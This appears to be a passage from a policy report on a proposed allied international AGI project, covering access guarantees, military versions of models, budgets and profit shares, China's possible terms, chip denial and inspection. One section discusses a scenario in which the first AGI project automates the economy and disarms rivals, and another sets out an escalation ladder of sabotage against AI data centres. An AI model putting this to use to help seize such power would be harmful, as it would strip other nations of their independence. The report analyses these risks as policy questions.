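A contract with the developer can't protect a partner from such an order, because the developer must obey the law. A president's promise would be stronger, but it binds the next president only politically, and Congress can override it, as Britain learned in 1946. Regulations are also easy to undo. In its last days the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. The rule would have controlled where companies stored the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect.

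The safest arrangement would be a treaty backed by an act of Congress. The act could exempt named bodies in member countries from licensing requirements for the project's models, and bar the Commerce Department from using an "is informed" letter against them except under an agreed emergency procedure. Congress could repeal the act, but only by a public vote.

Such a law would work mainly by giving the American company or agency that runs the model a legal basis to refuse an order to cut off exempt users. In June, Anthropic's lawyers faced a plausibly lawful order and had no clear right to refuse it. With a statutory exemption, the company could have kept serving the exempt users and asked a court to confirm that this was lawful. A president who believed the country was in danger might still cut off access, so an ally with essential services to protect would also want a copy of the model in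 its own country.

### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces have the most to lose from depending on an API. According to Narayan, the most capable models already have a role in drones, in defences against drones and in cybersecurity. An army that plans operations with an American API reveals parts of its plans to the provider, and could lose the service in a conflict that the United States opposed. A licensed copy would solve both problems, but the United States would be most reluctant to hand over copies for military use.

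#### Separate versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, which shows one way to separate civilian and security uses. A project could likewise train one model and offer a guarded version to the public, a less restricted version to members' cyber defenders, and a third version to armed forces. This would cost far less than training three models.

Partners could pay for abilities that only the United States may use. Belfield expects the US government to have first access and the greatest defence benefit, much as in the F-35 programme. An ally should ask which version of the models it will get before it agrees what to pay. It should also ask who decides when an ability belongs in the restricted version, because a host that controlled this choice could deny its partners the most valuable abilities one at a time.

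#### Agreed limits

Members would also need to agree on which uses of the models to forbid. They could agree not to use them against one another, as Roosevelt and Churchill did with the atomic bomb, or to spy on one another's citizens. The current US administration would probably resist wider limits. When the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, the company refused to allow fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and a federal judge ruled that the directive could not be enforced. On 5 June 2026, a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

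An ally that asks for similar limits will therefore be asking Washington to accept terms from a foreign government that it has refused from its own supplier. Allies have more to offer in return than the supplier did, and mutual limits would also protect Americans. But a limit on secret operations means little if nobody outside the agency can check it. Members could keep tamper-proof logs of military use and let a small team of cleared staff from several countries read them. Intelligence agencies would fight this, because the logs would reveal their targets. They might accept a narrower check that covered only operations against other members.

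#### Who gets new abilities first

Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that gets such a model early can use it to find weaknesses in software used worldwide. If it reports them, everyone gets the fix, but if it keeps them secret for its own operations, its allies remain exposed to anyone else who finds them.

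Partners should press hardest for early access to defensive abilities. A reasonable rule would give every member's cyber defenders a new model on the same day, and let each country decide on offensive operations within the agreed limits. The June executive order already set up a clearing house through which American agencies share information on software vulnerabilities. Opening a similar body to allied defenders would require little of the United States, and a refusal would suggest it wanted to keep some flaws for its own use.

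### Judging a promise of access

A government that receives an offer of access can check its terms against the events of 2026.

| Term | What to ask | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, versions and uses does it cover, and for which people and organisations? | The June order covered foreigners everywhere, even the developer's own staff |
| Delay | How long after American users will the partner get each new model? | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after its release |
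| Notice | How much warning comes before a suspension, and with what reasons? | None, and the letter gave no details |
| Appeal | Who can overturn a suspension, and how soon? | Governments lobbied the White House, and a private company went to court |

The scope of access should match the partner's needs, including the needs of its citizens who work in the United States and of its companies' foreign staff. Access should also cover successors to today's models. A right to use "Mythos 5", for example, would have lost much of its value on 1 September, when Mythos 5.1 appeared.

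Even if the United States keeps its promise to give partners access to the models, delay can make that access worthless. Free models are about four months behind the frontier, so a partner that waits one month for American tests and another for clearance loses half of the advantage of access. A good agreement would set a maximum delay in days, counted from the first use of a model outside its developer, because an announced release date can slip.

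Notice is the hardest of the four to negotiate, because some dangers require immediate action. The treaty could allow an immediate suspension of, say, 72 hours, and require written reasons and proof that a narrower measure wouldn't work before the suspension could be extended. In June the narrower measure was a filter against one technique, and blocked requests went to an older model. Anthropic had it ready in less than three weeks, and members could have kept most uses of Fable 5 in the meantime.

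An appeal has to go to someone other than the official who ordered the suspension. It could go to a panel of three, with Washington and the partner each choosing one member and agreeing on the third. The panel could rule within a week on whether the evidence justified the order. It would need to see classified material, so the project's members should give the panellists security clearance in advance. The right of appeal should also cover informal requests to companies, or Washington could avoid the panel by quietly asking developers to leave a partner out. A partner can detect this by comparing when its own agencies and American ones receive each new model.

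## Dividing the costs and the gains

Access to the models is only part of what a partner would get. The partner would also have to agree on what it would contribute, in what form, and what share of the profits it would receive. Countries outside the project would not be party to that agreement, so they would depend on whatever the members chose to promise them.

### Whether Washington still needs allied money

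Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt its computing equipment can draw. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and power connections for the other $12 billion. At this rate, the 1,246-megawatt Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site Epoch AI tracks, would have cost about $47 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) forecasts that Microsoft will complete a 2,263-megawatt site in Wisconsin in 2028, which would cost about $86 billion at the same rate.

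Private companies are paying for nearly all of this. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion on capital projects in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* (2026).

AI developers can now raise money from the public as well. In November 2026 Anthropic sold $81 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (The Irish Times, *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, including money from a private sale to suppliers and some extra shares. In the $500 billion budget worked out below, the eight allied founders would together pay $75 billion, less than two thirds of the amount Anthropic expected to keep.

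The United States therefore doesn't need allied money now, but it might if investors lost confidence. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) found that the combined free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had fallen to $62 billion over twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. For Amazon, Google and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. Such companies need lenders, and in a slump governments might be the only ones left. The project might also be too big for private investors. Forethought wants training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and expects that putting even $1 trillion into a single project could be politically difficult.

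Allies would probably get better terms from Washington by committing to invest if private funding fell below an agreed level than by adding money while private funding is plentiful. A binding commitment of this kind would cost them little now, and Washington couldn't easily get the same promise from a bank.

### Cash, goods and guarantees

The draft treaty lets members contribute money, services or products. Cash is the easiest to count, but a single payment wouldn't cover costs for long, because most of the cost of a data centre is equipment that wears out or becomes outdated within a few years. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, or about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. A founder would therefore have to keep paying or, under a rule like Intelsat's, accept a smaller share.

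Contributions in kind, such as electricity, are harder to value. On Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and use, the electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $600 million a year. An ally that paid its share only by powering one such site would need 16 years to contribute $9.4 billion. But if the machines were already installed but had no power, each year of delay would waste most of the site's $8.5 billion yearly cost. The ally would want credit for preventing that waste, while Washington would want to value the electricity at its ordinary price. They should agree on a price before the ally builds anything, perhaps the market rate plus a fixed bonus for early delivery.

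Governments can also offer things that companies can't buy. Forethought mentions commissioning power plants, waiving environmental restrictions, redirecting electricity and changing zoning rules. These measures cost a treasury little, but they may bring noise, pollution or higher bills to people who live near the site. A government that receives equity for such a waiver ought to set aside some of the income for those residents.

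Chips and chipmaking machines raise a different problem because private companies own them. The Dutch government would have to buy machines from ASML before it could give them to the project. This would cost the government as much as contributing cash, though spending the money at home would be easier to defend in parliament. The project would most value an earlier place in ASML's queue, which ASML's other customers would resent.

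The project could credit such deliveries by issuing equity to an ally only when the promised machines arrived and worked. Anthropic made a similar deal with the chip designer AMD, which agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as AMD's chips reached milestones for delivery and use. Members would also have to avoid counting contributions twice. According to Zinner, $12.5 billion of the money that Google and AMD paid at Anthropic's listing replaced financing they had already agreed to provide. An ally might similarly claim credit for chips that its companies would have sold to the United States anyway.

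Advance orders are the cheapest contribution if demand for chips holds up. Forethought suggests that governments commit to buying very large numbers of chips at a future date, which would make Nvidia and TSMC more confident about expanding production. If the eight allies promised to buy $75 billion of chips in three years and demand held up, they could resell the chips at cost and lose nothing. If the chips lost half their value, the allies would lose $37.5 billion. Assuming a one-in-five chance of that loss, the expected cost is $7.5 billion, a tenth of the sum promised, so Washington could reasonably refuse to treat the order as a $75 billion investment.

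The order might still be worth more to the project than it cost the allies if it led to a factory that nobody would otherwise build. But companies already make commitments on this scale. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic had about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Allied guarantees would add most if they extended beyond the years covered by the companies' own orders, or if chipmakers came to doubt that the companies could pay.

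### A $500 billion budget

At $38 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for about 13 gigawatts of capacity, more than ten times that of Colossus 2. The table applies Forethought's equity shares to that budget and to a hypothetical profit of $1 trillion a year, far more than any company earns today.

| | Equity | Payment | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $260 billion | $520 billion |
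| Other eight founders | 15% | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| Later investors | 23% | $115 billion | $230 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Nothing | $100 billion |
| Total | 100% | $450 billion | $1,000 billion |

The payments fall $50 billion short because countries in good standing receive their equity free. If every other country covered the gap in proportion to its share, the United States would pay $289 billion and the other founders $83 billion. If the United States covered the gap alone, it would pay $310 billion, or 62% of the budget for 52% of the profit, which Congress might not accept.

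A better solution is to charge later investors more. They would buy after the project had overcome some of its early risks, so a price 43% above the founders' would be defensible, and it would raise the missing $50 billion. But until they invested, the project would have only the founders' $335 billion, about two thirds of its budget. It would have to borrow the rest or start smaller, and if early results were poor, the later investors might never buy in.

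The allies would each pay about $9.4 billion if they split their $75 billion equally. If they paid in proportion to the size of their economies instead, New Zealand would pay only about $1 billion and Germany roughly $18 billion. Proportional payments would be easier on small founders but would give them less say, since equity also brings votes.

### Who would receive the profits

With equal shares, each allied founder would receive almost $19 billion a year in this example, twice what it originally paid. Countries in good standing would receive much less. If 180 countries qualified, the half of their 10% that is shared equally would give each about $280 million. The other half, shared according to population, would give India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, about $9 billion. Members would also receive a share of this pool, because the draft treaty gives them every benefit that non-members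 receive.

The equal split favours tiny countries. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people, so its $280 million would come to about $28,000 per person, while India's two payments together would come to about $6 per person. Much of the equal half would go to countries that could neither steal the weights nor race ahead without safeguards. The equal split therefore makes more sense as a way to win wide support for the project than as a way to discourage countries from doing those things.

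The profit also comes from customers, many of them in the countries that receive the payments. If India accounted for 3% of the project's sales and those sales were as profitable as the rest, Indian customers would supply $30 billion of the $1 trillion, more than three times what India got back. India could still gain, because the AI might be worth far more to its users than they paid. But a country that buys a lot of AI may benefit more from low prices than from a share of a monopoly's profits, so it should negotiate over both.

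A right to profits doesn't guarantee regular payments, either. Google's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus $9.1 billion, mainly because of its capital spending. A project that kept building data centres could likewise report large profits for years and distribute nothing. Washington could make that choice alone, because the budget is an ordinary decision. It could also reduce the profit by paying the American developer a generous fee or by selling to American users at cost.

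A share of revenue would be harder to avoid paying than a share of profit. If profit were a quarter of revenue, 2.5% of revenue would be worth as much as 10% of profit. Washington might resist because the project would have to pay even in a year of heavy investment, but the rate could start lower and rise as the project grew.

### What outsiders are promised besides money

Forethought's summary of the plan offers countries in good standing "cheap restricted API access". The draft treaty offers less. It would let them buy access only to models that the project has chosen to open up, and it sets no price. Those countries could also trade in products developed with AI. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its soil. They would also promise a fair share of "newly-valuable resources", a term the draft doesn't define. It could include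 resources in space, which advanced AI might make it possible to exploit.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the case for these promises by arguing that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. Whoever runs the project would decide what goals and rules the AI follows. If AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army and disarm every other military power. It could also stop anyone else from building a rival system. Other countries would then have only the power the project left them.

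Governments that expected the project to violate their sovereignty might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Forethought concludes that countries outside the project need both major benefits and credible reassurance that it won't violate their sovereignty later. Forethought is still reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

This argument depends on a fast and concentrated intelligence explosion, as Forethought acknowledges. If progress is slower, or competitors soon catch up, no project will be able to dominate the world. But a government outside the project that thought it had a one-in-ten chance of losing its independence would still have good reason to take precautions. If it attacked a data centre, the damage would be the same whether or not its fears were justified.

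Money alone can't provide this reassurance. A government that fears losing its army won't feel safer just because it receives $9 billion a year from the country that might disarm it, and it may become dependent on the payments. Building the promise of sovereignty into the models could strengthen it. The draft treaty already says that the limits on the AI's values should prevent loyalty to any single country or person. Members could add a rule that the AI must refuse to help attack a country in good standing, and let outside experts test whether it refuses. Armed forces would probably demand versions without the rule, which outsiders would fear most.

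### Buying shares instead of joining

Bostrom proposes a way for foreigners to take part without a new international organisation. Under "open global investment", one or more companies would develop AGI, and people, companies and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Foreign governments could own large stakes, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom thinks this would be quicker to arrange than a treaty because it is close to how the industry already works.

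Some governments already invest this way. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, was one of two investors that led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and the Emirati fund MGX was among the co-leaders (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value*, 2026). GIC had also invested a significant sum in the previous round (GIC, 2026). *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that ordinary Europeans could buy shares in the November listing.

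The table compares what an ally would get for $9.4 billion from each route.

| | Founding place in Forethought's project | Anthropic shares at the listing price |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | 1.9% of a $500 billion project | 0.6% of a company valued at $1.5 trillion |
| Income if yearly profit were $1 trillion and all paid out | About $19 billion | About $6 billion |
| Control | A founder's vote on major decisions | Very few votes, and no seat on the board |
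| Exposure to US law | A treaty limits what Washington may do, if it complies | Washington can restrict exports, ownership and voting |
| Leaving | Depends on the treaty | Sell the shares |

Anthropic's shares look expensive mainly because the company already has models and customers, while the project would start with neither. A government could also spread its money over several AI companies and sell its shares whenever it liked. Buying shares may be the better investment for a country that only wants income.

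Shares are a much weaker source of control. Anthropic's founders hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. Foreign investors could therefore buy every voting share on the market without being able to elect a director. The suppliers that invested privately, including an arm of Taiwan's TSMC, received shares with no vote on general matters, though Zinner points out that their supply and financing contracts give them other rights. Bostrom would ideally spread both votes and profits widely, but Anthropic's listing did much more to spread profits than votes.

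American law can reduce foreign shareholders' rights further. Bostrom notes that the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States can block a purchase, cap foreign ownership, or limit foreign investors' voting rights and access to information. A stake in the company doesn't guarantee use of its products either. The June 2026 order against Anthropic made no exception for countries whose state funds had invested in it.

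#### Whether shares are a fair way to divide the gains

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, ownership of it would have a coefficient of about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

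Both figures indicate extreme inequality, but neither measures what the poorest people would receive. Someone with no savings would get nothing directly from either arrangement. Bostrom replies that governments and charities could buy shares for these people, and that taxes on the companies and their shareholders would pay for public services in many countries. Forethought's plan would do more for poor countries, because they would receive a share without buying one.

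Most of the gains from open investment could also go to people who invested early. Investors bought roughly 8% of Anthropic at its November listing, and earlier holders kept the rest. People who think AI companies have endangered the public by racing may object to rewarding the founders of those companies on that scale. Governments could tax very large gains more heavily, but Bostrom's model would stop working if investors saw the tax as confiscation.

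### Whether the promises would last

The United States would have a practical reason to keep paying other countries only while it needed their chips and customers. If AI later automated almost the whole economy, the United States might need neither, and other countries could no longer pressure it to keep paying.

The allied founders might not defend the 10% set aside for outside countries in good standing. If members divided it among themselves in proportion to their equity, the United States would gain about $58 billion a year in the example and each of the other eight founders about $2 billion. The United States and five of those founders could make this change by amending the treaty. The outside countries would be safer if the treaty required most of those affected to consent to any cut.

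If AI made its owners enormously rich, honouring the promises would barely affect them. Bostrom writes that in the most extreme scenarios even one slightly generous investor could provide for everyone by giving away a tiny fraction of their wealth. But he adds that many people and governments care about their position relative to others, and that a distant prospect of charity may not reassure a government deciding whether to race. Shares whose price it can check every day might reassure it more.

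Past projects suggest that promises of money are more likely to be kept than promises of technology. Intelsat's members kept receiving their returns, and Washington cut off Britain in 1946 and Turkey in 2019 for security rather than financial reasons. A future government might therefore keep paying India its $9 billion while refusing to sell it the best models. No precedent shows whether a country would keep a promise to respect other countries' sovereignty after gaining overwhelming power over them.

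Outsiders can protect themselves best by asking for benefits early. They would give up large training runs immediately but receive nothing until the project made a profit, which might take years. A fixed payment from the first year would reduce that imbalance. They could also take some benefits as computing equipment in their own countries. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, $280 million would build a data centre of about 7 megawatts, which is tiny by frontier standards but enough to run some public services on open-weight models if the project cut off access. Larger sums could go into a fund held outside the United States, which Washington would find harder to seize.

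Mixed ownership might protect foreign governments' share of later profits from confiscation. Bostrom compares this to the way multinational companies bring in prominent local families as co-investors when they build in countries with weak legal systems. If American pension funds and politicians held the same class of shares as foreign governments, confiscating the profits would hurt those Americans too. Washington could still impose a special tax on foreign shareholders, so the treaty should forbid one.

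Outsiders should watch for countries, especially populous ones, losing their good standing shortly before a large payment is due, because the remaining countries would divide the share of any country that did. It would also be a bad sign if the developer's fee grew faster than the project's revenue, or if the project reinvested all its profits for a second or third year while cutting prices for American users.

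## Setting terms for China and other rivals

China could do more than any other outsider to make the project fail, because it has the second-largest stock of AI computing power and its developers are only months behind the frontier. Belfield thinks a rival that can't win the race has three choices: accept American dominance, make an agreement with the United States, or try to coerce it. The terms the project offers will influence which one China chooses.

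The table compares four sets of terms. Exclusion involves no agreement, so cheating there means getting round American controls.

| Terms | What China would gain | What it would give up or reveal | How China could cheat | How the United States could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and denial of chips | Freedom to train whatever it can | The best chips and AI-related trade | Smuggle chips, rent them abroad, steal weights | It has promised nothing |
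| Good standing | API access, trade, a share of profits | Training runs above a limit, and proof that it has stopped them | Train in secret, or copy models through the API | Tighten the limit, or offer poor access |
| Constrained participation | Evidence of what the project is doing, some chips or models | The location and use of its large data centres | Hide a site, or use inspections to spy | Open the project's sites but train elsewhere |
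| Joint project with shared control | Votes, profits, chips, perhaps part of the key to the weights | Independent frontier development | Keep a second project and feed it with stolen research | Keep the best work in a separate American project |

### Exclusion and the denial of chips

American policy in 2026 is closest to exclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted access to chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

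Belfield's project would take this policy further. Its members make nearly all the best chips and could sell them to the project first, or eventually only to the project. That would probably slow China down, since Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. But he also said China had ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips. If China stops relying on American chips, a threat to withhold them will lose most of its force. Washington may therefore be using up leverage it would need in a later negotiation.

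Belfield mentions a milder form of denial, in which manufacturers would limit how fast chips exchange data with one another. This would make it hard to join the chips into a cluster for frontier training. They could still run trained models, so members could sell them to countries they wouldn't trust with ordinary chips. China would buy them only if they were better than its own, and its engineers would look for a way to remove the limit.

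#### China's own organisation

Exclusion also gives China a reason to recruit its own partners. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation's stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented it the next day as an answer to the call of the Global South.

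The founders of China's AI governing body include Russia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the body as an attempt to shape technology rules outside the United Nations system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, an average of fewer than ten places a year for each country.

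The organisation's aims, as Xinhua lists them, do not include building a frontier model together, so it is more a rival to Pax Silica than to a joint AI project. Its members may care more about the Chinese models they can already download. AsiaOne reports that Xi used the launch to promote China's open-weight technology.

Kazakhstan has joined both groups, which prompted the American draft letter telling partners to choose. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch, a month after the United States had welcomed his country into Pax Silica for its critical minerals. Indonesia has done something similar on a smaller scale, by helping to found the Chinese organisation in July and endorsing the American-backed Kyoto Vision in October. Both governments gain from having a choice of two suppliers. An AI project that demanded loyalty from such countries would have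 to offer them more than either group does today.

### Sabotage as a reply to exclusion

A rival that expects to lose everything if the project succeeds has a reason to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on this. It argues that a state racing to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the AI or lost it, so they would sabotage its effort first. If every state expected this, none would race. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading powers.

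Sabotage could escalate in steps. A rival would begin by spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs. If those failed, it might openly attack power plants or data centres, with missiles as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make these steps clear to one another and build data centres away from cities. They also argue against an American Manhattan Project for AI, because rivals would notice it and might attack it. The same objection applies to an allied project that shuts China out.

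The American lead over China averages seven months, which is small enough to make sabotage tempting. An attack that halted American training for that long would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept working. But the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese data centres, and then both sides would stop. That prospect deters China only if it would rather be seven months behind than have both sides stop. A government that feared losing its independence might well prefer that both stop.

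Critics doubt that such threats would keep the peace. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers mainly threaten to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to mistake. To stop a rival's AI project, a government would have to strike first, in peacetime, when the project might be years from success. Arnold (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that rivals can't reliably tell how close a project is to succeeding. A better algorithm may bring a breakthrough without any new construction that satellites could detect, so a rival might strike too late or because of a false alarm.

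Hendrycks and Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the alternatives are worse and that a large project would be hard to hide from spies. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly rated at or below SL3, which supports the second point, since a determined state can probably see much of what those companies do. But an AI project that reached SL5 would keep spies out. Rivals would then know less and might assume the worst, so a project that improves its security needs to give them some other way to see what it is doing.

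Allied membership would make an open attack riskier for China. If half the machines were in countries such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, China would have to attack several states, including NATO members, to stop the project. Allied membership would do less to prevent covert attacks, because each extra site gives hackers another way in.

### Good standing in return for limits on training

Forethought proposes offering China good standing to give it a reason to accept the project. China would agree not to attack members or carry out training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. In return, it would get API access, trade, a share of the profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty.

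The money would be a weak incentive for China. With about 17% of the world's people, it would receive nearly $9 billion a year from a project that earned $1 trillion. In its report on the new organisation, Xinhua put the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at over 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion. Beijing would probably want much more than $9 billion a year to restrict an industry of that size.

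The limit would leave China a good deal of room at first. It allows 50 times the compute that GPT-4 took. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 41 weeks to reach the limit.

But the draft treaty lets the project change the limit, and such a change isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could lower the limit alone. Forethought has a good reason for flexibility, because better algorithms will let developers do more with the same compute. China would still be unwise to accept a limit that Washington could cut to a tenth the following year. The treaty could instead set a schedule of reductions in advance, or require the consent of the countries that have to obey the limit.

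Good standing also doesn't include the right to buy frontier chips, which China has the most trouble getting. Only members would have that right, and the draft defines frontier chips as "H100s or better". China can already buy the H200, which is better than the H100, so it would ask for a guaranteed supply of newer chips. Washington might offer chips that have limited connections to each other, which would help China use AI without helping it train a rival to the project's models.

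The dispute over Taiwan would complicate the promise about sovereignty. China claims Taiwan, so it could read the promise as a ban on using AI to defend the island. If Taiwan had joined the project as Chinese Taipei, the United States could treat a Chinese blockade as aggression against a member and end China's good standing. The treaty could explicitly take no position on Taiwan's status and list the specific acts it forbids, such as using the project's models to disable another government's communications. Even then, each side would probably want an exception for its own military plans.

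China could break the treaty by training a model in a hidden data centre. It could also keep to the treaty's wording by training several specialised models, each just below the limit, and combining them, so the treaty should count related training runs together. The United States could also keep to the wording while offering China only slow access to old models.

Weaker rivals such as Russia, Iran and North Korea don't appear close to training a frontier model, so they would give up little by accepting the training limit. They would give up more by accepting the ban on cyberattacks. North Korea would receive roughly $440 million a year in the $1 trillion example, but its hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange in February 2025. The project would probably have to defend itself against such a government whatever terms it offered.

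### The dispute over copying American models

API access would give China a way to copy the project's models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing products. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

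According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Developers do routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but that doesn't settle whether a company may distil a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

Sources also disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, blocking distillation would widen the American lead and leave China with a worse alternative to a deal, so Washington could offer less. If Chinese developers could manage without distillation, Washington would gain less from blocking it and would have to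 offer more.

Each side also tends to see the other as negotiating from weakness. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested in AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the advantage.

Forethought's conditions for good standing don't cover distillation. Distillation can take far less compute than 10²⁷ FLOP, so a country could copy the project's best models and stay within the training limit. The conditions could permit distillation only of models more than, say, six months old. The United States would lose little, because the best open-weight models would probably be about as good by then. China would get a legal source of training data, which its companies would risk losing if they kept copying newer models.

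### Inspection and limited access

Belfield would keep China out of the project but let it observe its work. In the final phase of his plan, the project would become the main place where rivals monitor frontier AI. Members would share information about their work and might admit inspectors. They could also use cryptographic methods that prove something about a computation without revealing its contents. Belfield suggests a "new START for AI", modeled on the START treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's nuclear forces.

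He also expects the project's gradual growth to reassure rivals. If members paid for one large cluster at a time, each bigger than the last, a member could hardly hide a second cluster of similar size. That argument is weaker in 2026, when American companies are building very large clusters outside any such programme. China could inspect every chip in the project and still miss a training run at a commercial data centre outside it. Inspection would reassure China much more if the remaining private and national projects had already joined the allied one, as they would in Belfield's previous phase.

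As a constrained participant, China would, like the United States, have to declare its large data centres, report major training runs and let foreigners check both. In return it could receive limited chips, API access, or the results of the project's safety tests. The United States would have more to disclose, because it has about five times China's share of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Both militaries would object, because visitors who learned how a data centre gets its power and cooling would also know how to disable it.

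Whether inspection is worth the delay it causes depends heavily on how likely sabotage is. If excluding China created a 20% chance of an attack that stopped the project for a year, the expected delay would be 2.4 months. If inspection cut that chance to 5% but slowed the work by a month, the expected delay would fall to 1.6 months. If the original chance were only 10% and inspection again cut it by three quarters, the expected delay would be 1.2 months with exclusion and 1.3 with inspection. These numbers are illustrative, and they ignore the harm an attack would do beyond the delay, including the risk of war. Counting that harm would favour inspection.

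The United States would also want to know how fast China was progressing. A report that Chinese developers were further behind than expected could give the project time for more safety tests. A report that they had caught up might speed up the race, so inspection is safer when it comes with agreed limits on training.

### A joint project with shared control

Belfield considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable", because of the military importance of frontier AI and the risk of espionage.

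Forethought would invite China to join, but only later. Like other members, China would need the project's approval for its own large training runs and would have to accept oversight to verify that the resulting AI couldn't "meaningfully automate" AI research. Such checks would probably reveal more about China's training methods than counting chips alone would.

Membership would give China little control. On a $500 billion budget, the entire 23% stake reserved for later investors would cost China $115 billion. If the 10% stake for countries in good standing carried no votes, China would then have 25.6% of the votes and the United States 57.8%, so the United States could still decide ordinary matters alone. China couldn't block a major decision by itself, because the other members would hold more than two thirds of the votes. It could block one with the support of four allied founders holding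 equal shares, but under Forethought's main proposal those four could already do that without China.

China's votes would be more useful to Washington because the United States would need only 8 votes from other members to reach two thirds, and China could supply them all. The two countries could then reach that threshold even if every ally voted against them. Before allies invite China, they should therefore get the treaty to specify how many founders must also agree, which it does not yet do.

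A full partnership would mean giving China a founder's vote and a share of the key to the model weights. The two governments would then have to agree on whether, for example, the AI may criticise a head of state or help police monitor dissidents. Either might suspect the other of saving its best researchers for a secret national project. Such a partnership therefore seems unrealistic while the two countries are preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, though they might still work together on something narrower, such as methods for testing whether a model obeys its operators.

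#### Russia and the International Space Station

Russia's part in the International Space Station is the best precedent for including a rival in an expensive technical project. The United States invited Russia to join in 1993, partly to use its experience with space stations and partly to give its rocket engineers an alternative to selling their skills to states such as Iran. Around the same time, Russia agreed to restrict a sale of rocket engine technology to India. The United States used a place in the project to prevent the spread of a dangerous technology, which is also the purpose of the offer to China that Forethought proposes.

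In 1998, fifteen governments signed the agreement that governs the International Space Station. The United States paid a Russian company to build the first module and provided most of the station's electricity. Russia supplied the thrusters that keep the station in orbit. Each partner kept legal control of the modules it contributed. Partners had to share the technical data that others needed to connect and operate the equipment safely, but not their knowledge of how to build rockets. They could also restrict any further use of the data they shared.

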